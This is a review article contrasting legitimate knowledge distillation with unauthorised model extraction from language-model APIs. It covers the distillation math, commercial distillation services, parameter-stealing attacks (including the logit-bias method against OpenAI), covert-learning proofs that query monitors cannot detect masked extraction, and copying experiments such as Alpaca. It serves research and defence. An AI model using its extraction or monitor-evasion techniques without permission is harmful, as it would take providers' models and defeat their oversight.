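# Legitimate Knowledge Distillation and Adversarial Model Extraction: How They Are Told Apart, and the Ethical Dispute

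## What distillation and model extraction are

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to obtain a small, cheap model that does nearly as well as a large one. Model extraction is the computer-security term for copying a model's behaviour or internal parameters by querying it without permission. The extractor queries the model through its API (the interface that lets programs send requests to a hosted model and receive answers) and can then train a student on the replies.

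The two procedures overlap so much that a company may practise one and denounce the other. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models, but also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method". Unauthorised distillation is a neutral name for the disputed case, in which the company that runs the teacher and sells access to it (the provider) has forbidden distillation.

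### Distillation as first proposed

In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a method called model compression. It starts with an ensemble, a group of models whose pooled predictions tend to be more accurate than any single member's but take a lot of computing to produce. Ba and Caruana explain in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the method passes unlabelled data through the ensemble, collects the resulting scores, and trains a small network to reproduce them. The small networks had 1000 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were often just as accurate.

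This works without known correct answers because the ensemble's scores serve as labels. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would also repeat the teacher's mistakes, so researchers measure capability and fidelity separately. Capability is how well the student solves tasks, judged against correct answers. Fidelity is how closely its answers match the teacher's, whether or not they are correct.

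A teacher's scores can be better training material than the original labels. On a speech-recognition benchmark, Ba and Caruana trained a shallow network with about 12 million parameters on the original labels and got a phoneme error rate of 23.1%. When they trained a shallow network of about the same size to match the averaged scores of nine deeper networks, the error rate was 21.6%.

The name "distillation" and the usual form of the mathematics come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues argued that the small probabilities on wrong answers hold much of what a large model has learned. A good image model will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will mistake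 a BMW for a carrot far more rarely still. The bare label "BMW" leaves that out. To bring it into view, they divide every logit z by a temperature T before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a teacher model gives a picture the scores 4 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the wrong answers' share of the probability rises from about an eighth to a third.

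The student trains at the same raised temperature, on this loss (the quantity that training tries to make small):

L = α · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − α) · (−log r)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's softened probability for class i, qᵢ is the student's, and r is the probability the student gives the correct class at temperature 1. The first term is lowest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term trains the student on the correct labels, as in ordinary training. Hinton and colleagues found that it generally worked best with a much lower weight than the first, and it drops out when there are no labels. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's gradients by a factor of roughly T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

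Suppose two students both give BMW a score of 4. One scores garbage truck 2 and carrot 0, as the teacher does, and the other swaps those two scores. Both give BMW a probability of 0.87, so their loss on the label is the same, 0.14. Against the teacher's probabilities at temperature 2, before multiplying by T², the first student's loss is 0.83, the lowest possible, and the second's is 0.99. Training on the teacher's probabilities therefore raises the second student's score for garbage truck and lowers its score for carrot, so the student learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

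In the first experiments, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits and a smaller one that made 146. The smaller network made only 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities.

They then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected a single number in the student, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned about threes from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. Anyone who collects a model's full probabilities may therefore learn about things they never asked about.

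### What a language model can teach with

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each prediction is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss at each position as the same sum, now over every token in the vocabulary. Computing this loss requires the probability the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A company that distils its own model has all of these probabilities, while an outside customer may get only text.

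A student model can be trained on the teacher's text alone. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher writes an answer and the student learns to predict it token by token, exactly as it would learn from an answer written by a person. The AI company Thinking Machines points out in *On-Policy Distillation* that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, so training on them serves the same objective as training on the probabilities themselves. A provider that withholds the probabilities therefore makes copying less efficient, because each token is only one draw from the teacher's distribution, but the student is still trained to match that distribution.

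Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the working they show before the final answer, so the student can learn from the intermediate steps as well as the result. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts with the reasoning and responses of another open model, QwQ-32B. The student scored 60% on AIME'24, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

The teacher can also score text that the student generates. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. The penalty on a token is the natural logarithm of the student's probability minus the natural logarithm of the teacher's. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is about 2.3.

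Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. The company compares training on a teacher's answers to watching a grandmaster play in positions a novice will seldom reach, and on-policy distillation to having someone grade each of your own moves.

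On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, who started from a student that scored 55.0% on AIME'24 after training on a teacher's outputs. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts for being right, raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% using 1,800 hours.

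It does need the teacher to give a probability for each token of text that somebody else wrote, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. Song and Zheng list substitutes for when only text is available. The student's builder can train it on the teacher's written answers and explanations. They can also train a separate model to tell the teacher's responses from the student's and reward the student when its responses pass for the teacher's, or turn the differences between the two sets of responses into an explicit marking scheme. Any customer can also ask the teacher to judge a student's attempt, since the verdict is text.

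More signal from the teacher model does not guarantee a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with broadly similar scores, and the one that reasoned more like the student consistently gave better results.

### Model extraction

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define the attack formally. The attacker has black-box access, meaning that they can send queries to a privately owned model and read the answers but cannot see its parameters, and they may have a limited budget of queries. They want a surrogate, which is to say a student, that reproduces the way the target turns inputs into outputs. The work has three phases:

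1. Design prompts that probe what the model can do.
2. Submit them through the API and record the answers.
3. Train the surrogate on the recorded pairs, by minimising a loss that measures how far its outputs are from the target's.

These are the steps of model compression in 2006, with prompts in place of the unlabelled data and the target model in place of the ensemble. The definition describes an attack only because Zhao and colleagues introduce it with the word "illicitly". They also offer a technical distinction, that traditional distillation requires direct access to the teacher's parameters while extraction uses only inputs and outputs. This is hard to accept, because the ensemble in model compression supplied only scores, sequence-level distillation has used text alone for a decade, and the commercial services described below distil for customers who never see the teacher's parameters.

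The security term is also broader than distillation. Zhao and colleagues include attempts to reconstruct a model's weights, recover passages of its training data and steal the hidden instructions a business has written for it. A person can do any of these without training a student. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, put model extraction first among eleven major types of attack and match it to entries in two American catalogues, from the standards agency NIST and the research organisation MITRE. So the field has a settled name for the offence, but the name does not help much in classifying a particular batch of queries, which may look the same whether or not the sender has permission.

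### Accepted uses

The clearest accepted case is a company that distils its own model into a smaller one. Anthropic says that the leading laboratories routinely do this to make cheaper versions for their customers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from R1. It built them on Qwen and Llama, two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download under a licence.

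Providers also sell distillation. *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's documentation as of May 2026, describes a service in which the customer picks a teacher and a student and uploads a file of prompts. Amazon collects the teacher's responses, may add similar prompts of its own for variety, and trains the student on up to 15,000 prompt-response pairs. Customers can also supply answers that the teacher has already given them in normal use. The student must be one that Amazon has paired with the chosen teacher, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for model distillation*. In *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*, Amazon advertises students that are up to 75% cheaper to run than the original, with under 2% loss of accuracy on some uses.

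Google's version also passed on the teacher's reasoning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, as of June 2026, the student (Gemini 2.5 Flash) trained on both the responses and the "raw thoughts" of the teacher (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Customers needed approval, and access initially lasted 30 days. A single job could include up to 50,000 prompts with up to five responses each, for a total of 250,000 responses. Sampling and training ran in one step, and a later job had to sample the same data again. The customer therefore seems to have been buying a finished student, which stayed on Google's platform, rather than reasoning traces to take away.

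With *Model Distillation in the API* (2024), OpenAI let any developer store the outputs of its large models, use them to fine-tune (train further) a smaller OpenAI model, and test the result, all on its own platform. The service relied on fine-tuning tools that OpenAI is now phasing out. In May 2026 the company closed them to organisations that had never used them, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice.

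The last accepted case is distillation from an open-weight teacher whose licence allows people to train on its outputs, so its developer has given everyone permission in advance. The student's builder can run the teacher on their own machines, without an account and with access to the full token probabilities. Thinking Machines used open-weight models as both teachers and students, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a commercial service for models such as Llama 3.1. Licences vary, though, and being able to download a model does not by itself give a person permission to train another model on its outputs.

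### Six features that might separate them

In every accepted case of distillation, someone chooses prompts, collects a teacher model's answers and trains a student model on them, as in extraction. Any difference between the two must lie in one or more of six features of how people do this.

- Permission: whether the provider has agreed to this use of its model's answers, most often through the terms of service, the contract that a customer accepts before sending any queries.
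- Means of access: whether the queries come from an approved account in the customer's own name, or through false identities, resold access or some other way round a restriction.
- Purpose. Amazon and Google pitch their services at customers who want a cheaper model for a particular job, whereas providers object most to students that would compete with the teacher.
- The pattern of queries, including their number, their range of subjects and their timing. Sheer volume is a weak sign by itself, given what a single approved Google job can request.
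- The kind of output taken: final answers, verdicts, reasoning traces or token probabilities.
- The resulting student, meaning how capable it is, how faithfully it copies the teacher and who controls it afterwards.

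## Theorems on what queries reveal and whether a provider can tell

Mathematicians have exact results on two of the six features, the kind of output taken and the pattern of queries. For some models, they have calculated how many answers are enough to reconstruct the whole model. They have also proved that, for some models, a provider who studies only the queries cannot reliably detect someone copying the model.

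### Solving for a model's parameters

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that takes d numbers as input and returns a probability. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and converts the total t to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The d weights and the bias make d+1 unknown parameters. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, observed that σ can be inverted, so if the model returns p, the total was ln(p/(1−p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and d+1 independent equations are necessary and sufficient to solve for all of them.

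An attacker queries a model that has two inputs and so three unknowns. The queries (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) return 0.5, 0.731 and 0.269.

- At (0,0) the weights drop out and only the bias is left. Since ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, the bias is 0.
- At (1,0) the total is the first weight plus the bias. Since ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, the first weight is 1.
- At (0,1) the total is ln(0.269/0.731) = −1, so the second weight is −1.

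The attacker can now compute the model's output for any input. For the input (3,1), the total is 3 − 1 = 2, so the output is σ(2) = 0.881. Any other three inputs would have worked, provided they did not all lie on one line.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained on public data. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's prices at the time, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on how many input features the model has, so training on more records doesn't protect it.

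Querying a neural network also gives the attacker equations, but they cannot be solved directly, so the attacker searches for parameters that fit the answers by minimising a loss. This is distillation, since the attacker is training a student on the teacher's probabilities. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test examples.

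A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests until each reaches an end point, or "leaf", so it has no formula that can be solved for its parameters. But the services of the time returned a confidence value with each label, and Tramèr and colleagues used that value to identify the leaf. They changed one feature of an input at a time and noted when the value changed, which showed them where the tests divided the inputs. On BigML, a commercial prediction service, they copied two trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, and the copies matched on every input tested. Copying two logistic regressions on Amazon's service took 650 and 1,485 queries. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, and they reported the results to the affected services in February 2016.

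If a provider returns only a label and withholds the probabilities, each answer gives the attacker an inequality instead of an equation. In the two-input example, the label "yes" at (1,0) shows only that the first weight plus the bias is positive. Doubling all three parameters would leave every label unchanged, so labels can reveal the boundary between "yes" and "no" but not the parameters themselves. To find a point on that boundary, the attacker can take one input labelled "yes" and one labelled "no", query their midpoint, and repeat with whichever half still has different labels at its ends. Ten queries narrow the gap between the two inputs by a factor of about 1,000.

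With labels alone, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that matched the original model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times more queries than with probabilities. An attacker solving equations from probabilities can send random inputs in a single batch, whereas one using binary search on labels chooses each query based on the last answer, and the queries cluster around the decision boundary. Withholding probabilities therefore forces an attacker to send more queries and may also make copying easier to detect.

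### The last layer of a language model

Nobody can solve for all the billions of parameters in a large language model this way, but the same sort of algebra works on one layer. To choose the next token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. It then multiplies the hidden state by this layer, a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a raw score for every token. The hidden state is much shorter than the list of scores: in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it has 4,096 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

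A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows why this matters. Its table has the rows (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1). The hidden state (2,1) produces the scores 2, 1, 3, 1, and the hidden state (0,1) produces 0, 1, 1, −1. A third hidden state, (2,3), produces 2, 3, 5, −1, which is the first list plus twice the second. Every other list of scores will also be a mixture of the first two, so an outsider can find the size of the hidden state by collecting enough lists and counting how many are independent.

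Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They sent more than h random prompts, stacked the scores and used a standard matrix decomposition to count the independent directions. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true hidden size. The decomposition also gives the table of weights, up to a change of coordinates. Changing the coordinates of the hidden state and adjusting the table to compensate leaves the scores the same, so queries cannot be used to distinguish the two versions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) examines a refinement that narrows this ambiguity to rotations and reflections by using the fact that the model rescales its hidden states to lie on a sphere.

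Commercial APIs did not return raw scores, so Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which developers use to steer a model's output. The researchers added a large bias to four obscure tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was originally most likely. Subtracting that token's log-probability and the bias from each of the four log-probabilities gave their original scores relative to it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering the full scores for one prompt takes 25,000 queries.

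| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues attacked only models that OpenAI had given them permission to attack. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes they recovered were right and asked them not to publish those of the gpt-3.5 models. They did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted the data from the layers they did extract. Someone without OpenAI's permission could have sent the same queries.

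Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues sent their findings to every vulnerable service they knew of. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues had suggested was to refuse any request that uses both a bias on the scores and log-probabilities, because the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. Their best method without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries for each score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. All their methods need some way of biasing the scores.

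The stolen layer is a small part of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it would hold 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, weights, roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the nonlinear layers beneath it, and Zhao and colleagues judge full recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the last layer has no immediate practical consequences, and they left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does. Someone building a rival product has more use for the model's answers than for this layer.

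An attacker trying to extract a model's last layer repeats a prompt thousands of times while varying the tokens it biases across the vocabulary, which hardly any ordinary customer would do. Someone collecting answers to train a student model sends ordinary prompts, so it is much less clear that the provider could recognise what they are doing.

### Queries that hide their purpose

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether a person can learn a function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer gains nothing useful. Their motivating case is a biologist whose laboratory experiments anyone can watch. They point out that the question also applies to a customer copying a hosted model while the provider monitors the traffic. The provider already knows the model, so the customer needs to hide the purpose of the queries.

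An observer who sees the answers inevitably learns something, so Canetti and Karchmer require only that the observer learn no more than anyone could from random examples, meaning random inputs with their correct outputs. There must be a fast program, called the simulator, that takes only such examples and produces a fake record of queries and answers. If no fast algorithm can tell the fake record from the real one, the observer learned nothing from the real one beyond what the random examples provide.

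They first met the standard for parity functions. A parity function has a secret string of bits. It returns 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in the positions the secret marks, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can choose the inputs can learn the secret one bit at a time by querying 1000, then 0100, and so on, but a watcher would immediately see what they were doing.

So the learner masks each question. Say the secret is 1011 and the learner wants its third bit, which the unmasked question 0010 would return. The learner first sends some random inputs, including 1100, 0110 and 1001. In private, they add the first and third of these bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0, to get 0101. They then add the real question, 0010, and send the result, 0111. The function returns 0. It had earlier returned 1 for 1100 and 0 for 1001, and the three answers add up to 1, which is the third bit of the secret. This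 works because the parity of a sum is the sum of the parities. The watcher sees 0111 but cannot tell which bit the learner wanted, because 0111 is also 0110 plus 0001 and could equally be a question about the fourth bit.

Canetti and Karchmer assume that the function's answers are sometimes wrong, so the learner can mix in only a few random inputs before the errors swamp the result. A watcher could exploit this by working out which mixture each possible question would require and looking for one with few inputs. To prevent this, the learner in the full method also flips a few bits of the masked query at random. The watcher then has to solve the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) problem, which is to find a secret string from many parity equations, some of them false. If every equation were true, ordinary algebra would solve it, as it does in the attack on logistic regression, but nobody knows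 a fast method when some are false. The flipped bits also make the learner's decoded answers less reliable. Canetti and Karchmer guarantee only that each one is right more than 50.1% of the time, so the learner asks every question repeatedly under fresh masks and takes the majority answer.

If LPN is as hard as cryptographers believe, no fast algorithm can distinguish the masked queries from random strings. Canetti and Karchmer extended the technique to decision trees of polynomial size, whose number of nodes grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs. Such a tree behaves roughly like a weighted vote among simple parity functions, and the masked queries reveal which ones carry weight. The result holds for uniformly random input bits and needs the stronger assumption that solving LPN with an n-bit secret takes time growing at least as fast as 2 to the power nᶜ, for some constant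 c above zero.

### The limit on defences that watch queries

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) treats the attacker as a covert learner and the provider's detector as the party watching its queries. An observational defence tries to catch extraction by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. Karchmer calls it complete if benign customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and stops them from copying the model. The theorem states that, for any model a polynomial-size decision tree can compute, an efficient observational defence that meets even a basic form of completeness cannot be sound, unless the strong version of the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption is false.

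Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of the customers who send random inputs. If it flagged extractors who send masked queries noticeably more often than that, it would be a fast way to tell masked queries from random ones, and anyone could use it to attack LPN. By assumption no such method exists, so about 99% of extractors also go undetected, and each gets a good copy of the model. A stricter threshold would flag more extractors, but it would flag innocent customers at the same rate. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so a more sophisticated one would do no better.

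Karchmer also extended the result to cases where each input varies independently but its two possible values are not equally likely. That version covers a narrower class of models, those whose output depends on only a few of their inputs.

Trying every possible secret in LPN takes 2ⁿ steps. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) recounts that a 2003 algorithm cut this to about 2 to the power n/log n, a saving too slight to contradict even the strong version of the assumption. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) showed that LPN is hard at the noise level used in the parity construction if two problems about error-correcting codes are hard in their worst cases, though this does not yet match what is known for the analogous problem in lattice cryptography. Attacks on lattice problems have themselves improved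 somewhat. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers described a new quantum attack on structured lattices and mentioned slightly subexponential non-quantum attacks. Neither was an attack on LPN, but LPN's hardness is also unproven, and people believe in it because nobody has yet found a fast enough algorithm.

### Where the limit stops

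The theorem applies to a provider willing to serve customers whose queries look random. A fraud-scoring model that takes a row of numbers may have such customers. But people send language models sentences, and a provider could refuse strings of random tokens without losing customers. A language model is also very different from a small decision tree, and the masking trick depends on adding inputs together bit by bit, which has no obvious counterpart for English prompts. The theorem therefore does not show that extraction from a language model is undetectable.

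With language models, detection may fail for a simpler reason. Canetti and Karchmer treat covert learning as trivial whenever random examples are enough to learn from, because the learner can just ask for random examples. Distillation from text comes close to this. The method that Thinking Machines used for the student described earlier did not need specially constructed questions. A detector that watches queries would find nothing unusual in prompts drawn from the same mixture that ordinary customers send, whether or not LPN is hard. But real copiers have reason to depart from that mixture, since they want many answers quickly on the subjects where their student is weak. Researchers have run experiments to measure how far these habits reveal them.

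A provider can also alter the answers it sends to a suspect instead of only watching, which takes it outside Karchmer's definition. Canetti and Karchmer offer a partial countermeasure, in which a learner who already has some answers known to be genuine mixes those questions in with the masked ones. The provider cannot tell the two kinds apart, so it cannot alter the answers to only one kind. But the learner has to get the genuine answers from somewhere. If the provider slightly altered every answer for everyone, the learner would have no genuine answers to compare against, but honest customers would get altered answers too.

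The detector in the theorem uses only queries. It has no information about who is paying, whether fifty accounts share a card, or whether a customer gave a false name or bought access from a reseller, and masking the queries does not hide those facts. Collecting them burdens innocent customers, however. Carlini and colleagues noted that one person can evade a limit on suspicious queries by posing as many, and that preventing this means pooling all users' queries, which carries significant privacy risks.

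## Experiments on copying a model through its answers

People copy a model through its answers for two main reasons, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call theft and reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Each calls for a different kind of copy. In theft, the copier wants the teacher's skill without paying to develop it, while in reconnaissance the copier wants a private stand-in for the teacher on which to prepare further attacks.

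A student's capability is the share of its answers that are correct, and its fidelity is the share that match the teacher's, right or wrong. Suppose a teacher gets eight of ten questions right. A student that gets all ten right has a capability of 100% and a fidelity of 80%, while one that repeats all the teacher's answers has a capability of 80% and a fidelity of 100%. A company that steals a model to get a cheap product would choose the first student. An attacker who wants to trick the teacher would choose the second, because an input that tricks a faithful copy will often trick the original too.

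Fidelity is the harder of the two to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues trained the same image classifier ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but on only 67.1% of images altered to cause mistakes. The researchers concluded that an extractor could not get much past 93.4% even with the teacher's own training data, because some of a network's behaviour depends on chance during training.

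One theft experiment used a teacher trained on a billion Instagram images. A student trained on the teacher's answers for about 130,000 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, had the correct label among its top five guesses 86.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the same student trained on ImageNet's own labels. With all 1.3 million photographs, the figures were 94.3% and 93.7%. A copier gains only the improvement over what they could have built without the teacher, which here was about one percentage point or less.

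### Cheap copies, 2019 to 2023

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. They made each teacher by training BERT further on a single task, and they started each student from the same public BERT. Their queries were text from Wikipedia or random strings of words.

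One teacher classified sentences as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy. A student trained on Wikipedia queries scored 91.4%, and one trained on random words scored 90.1%. Each used 67,349 queries, which would have cost $62.35 at Google's prices. Another teacher, which answered questions about a passage, scored 90.6 out of 100. Its student scored 86.1 after training on 87,599 nonsense questions, at an estimated cost of $115.

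The students could be trained with much less teacher output than these totals suggest. With a tenth of the queries, the sentiment student still scored 89.6%. Returning only labels, without probabilities, lowered the students' scores by less than one percentage point, whereas label-only attacks on the simpler models that Tramèr and colleagues studied needed up to 100 times more queries. Each student started from BERT, which was already trained on English text, so it only had to learn one task from the teacher's answers.

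Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford then tried to copy a general assistant on a small budget in *Alpaca*. They began with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 more, for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours and cost less than $100. When the five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

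The Alpaca team disclosed where its data came from. It gave three reasons for restricting Alpaca to academic research, one of which was that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. The team also said it had not designed adequate safety measures, and it later took down the public demonstration, citing cost and weak content filters.

The 90-to-89 result made copying look easier than it was. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

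The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the trained student also wrote a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original LLaMA. When asked the same question again, ChatGPT wrote a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, so crowd workers without expert knowledge often mistook confident errors for good answers.

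Copying a narrow skill worked better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27. They concluded that a small amount of further training mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, and that starting with a larger model helps more than adding imitation data.

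### What reasoning traces added

A student model trained on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 saw mostly finished answers. Reasoning models also write out their steps, and in 2025 researchers found that a student could learn a great deal from a small number of these traces. For *s1* (2025), researchers trained a model on 1,000 questions, chosen from a pool of 59,000 and paired with reasoning traces from a Google model. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the resulting model's reasoning performance as strong. It also found that scores rise with longer reasoning, another effect reported for s1, even in models that have not been distilled, so this effect is not evidence of copying.

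*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared training on full traces with training on final answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 74.9% when trained on traces and 6.1% when trained on answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%. Part of this gap is probably unrelated to the teacher's knowledge, since a student trained to write only the final answer cannot work through the problem in writing first.

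Hiding the traces may protect a provider less than these scores suggest. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that another model can write plausible reasoning steps from a teacher's answers and summaries, and that students trained on those steps do better than students trained only on the answers and summaries.

These results are consistent with the 2023 finding about style. A thousand worked problems contain few facts, so a student model that improves after training on them must already have had most of the necessary knowledge. Training on the traces probably improved its ability to apply that knowledge over many steps, and the open models available as students in 2025 had much more knowledge than the 2023 LLaMA.

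### Six methods under the same conditions

Copying studies have used different teachers, students and numbers of queries, so their results are hard to compare. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six copying methods on the same pair of models. The teacher was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and the student was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Meta had already trained both to follow instructions. Each method was limited to 1,000 queries and to the text of the teacher's answers. Most methods used prompts from a pool in which 80% were real users' requests to chatbots and the rest came from public question sets.

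- SeqKD is sequence-level distillation on the teacher's full answers.
- Model Leeching puts each query into a template and keeps only the answer itself from the teacher's reply.
- QEDKS starts from three questions and expands them with templates and follow-up questions.
- SODA takes the SeqKD student and trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
- LoRD repeatedly compares the student's own attempts with the teacher's answer.
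- GAD rewards the student when a second model mistakes its answers for the teacher's.

Liu and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six tests covering science, general knowledge, common sense, popular misconceptions and school mathematics. For fidelity, they compared the student's and teacher's replies to 3,000 open-ended prompts with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. They scaled it so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. They also varied the number of queries for four of the methods. Each cell below gives capability, then fidelity.

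| Method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
| LoRD | not tested | 57.41%, 0.289 | not tested |
| GAD | not tested | 55.80%, 0.148 | not tested |

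At 1,000 queries, SeqKD and Model Leeching have almost the same capability but differ widely in fidelity. Model Leeching keeps only the answer, so its student can solve problems without sounding like the teacher. Scores also vary widely by subject. GAD had the lowest average but the highest score in mathematics, 86.05%. On general knowledge it scored only 35.10%, compared with 63.35% for Model Leeching.

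Liu and colleagues do not report the student's score before training, which makes it hard to say how much it gained. The nearest substitute is the student trained with SeqKD on 100 queries, which scored 60.70%. SeqKD adjusted the student's weights once for every 32 examples and went through the data once, so 100 queries produced only three or four adjustments, and that student was probably still close to the untrained one. Using 1,000 queries added 0.4 points, and using 10,000 left the student slightly worse. Most of the 61.10% scored with 1,000 queries therefore probably came from ability the student already had. In another part of the benchmark, SeqKD with the same two models and 1,000 queries scored 58.29%, so small gaps between methods mean little.

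Much of the fidelity was probably also there from the start, because Meta had trained both models. In a separate set of experiments, the student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. With 1,000 answers from a larger Qwen model, SeqKD reached a fidelity of −0.019. QEDKS did best in these experiments, with a capability of 63.34% compared with 57.62% for SeqKD, although it had done worse than SeqKD on the Llama models.

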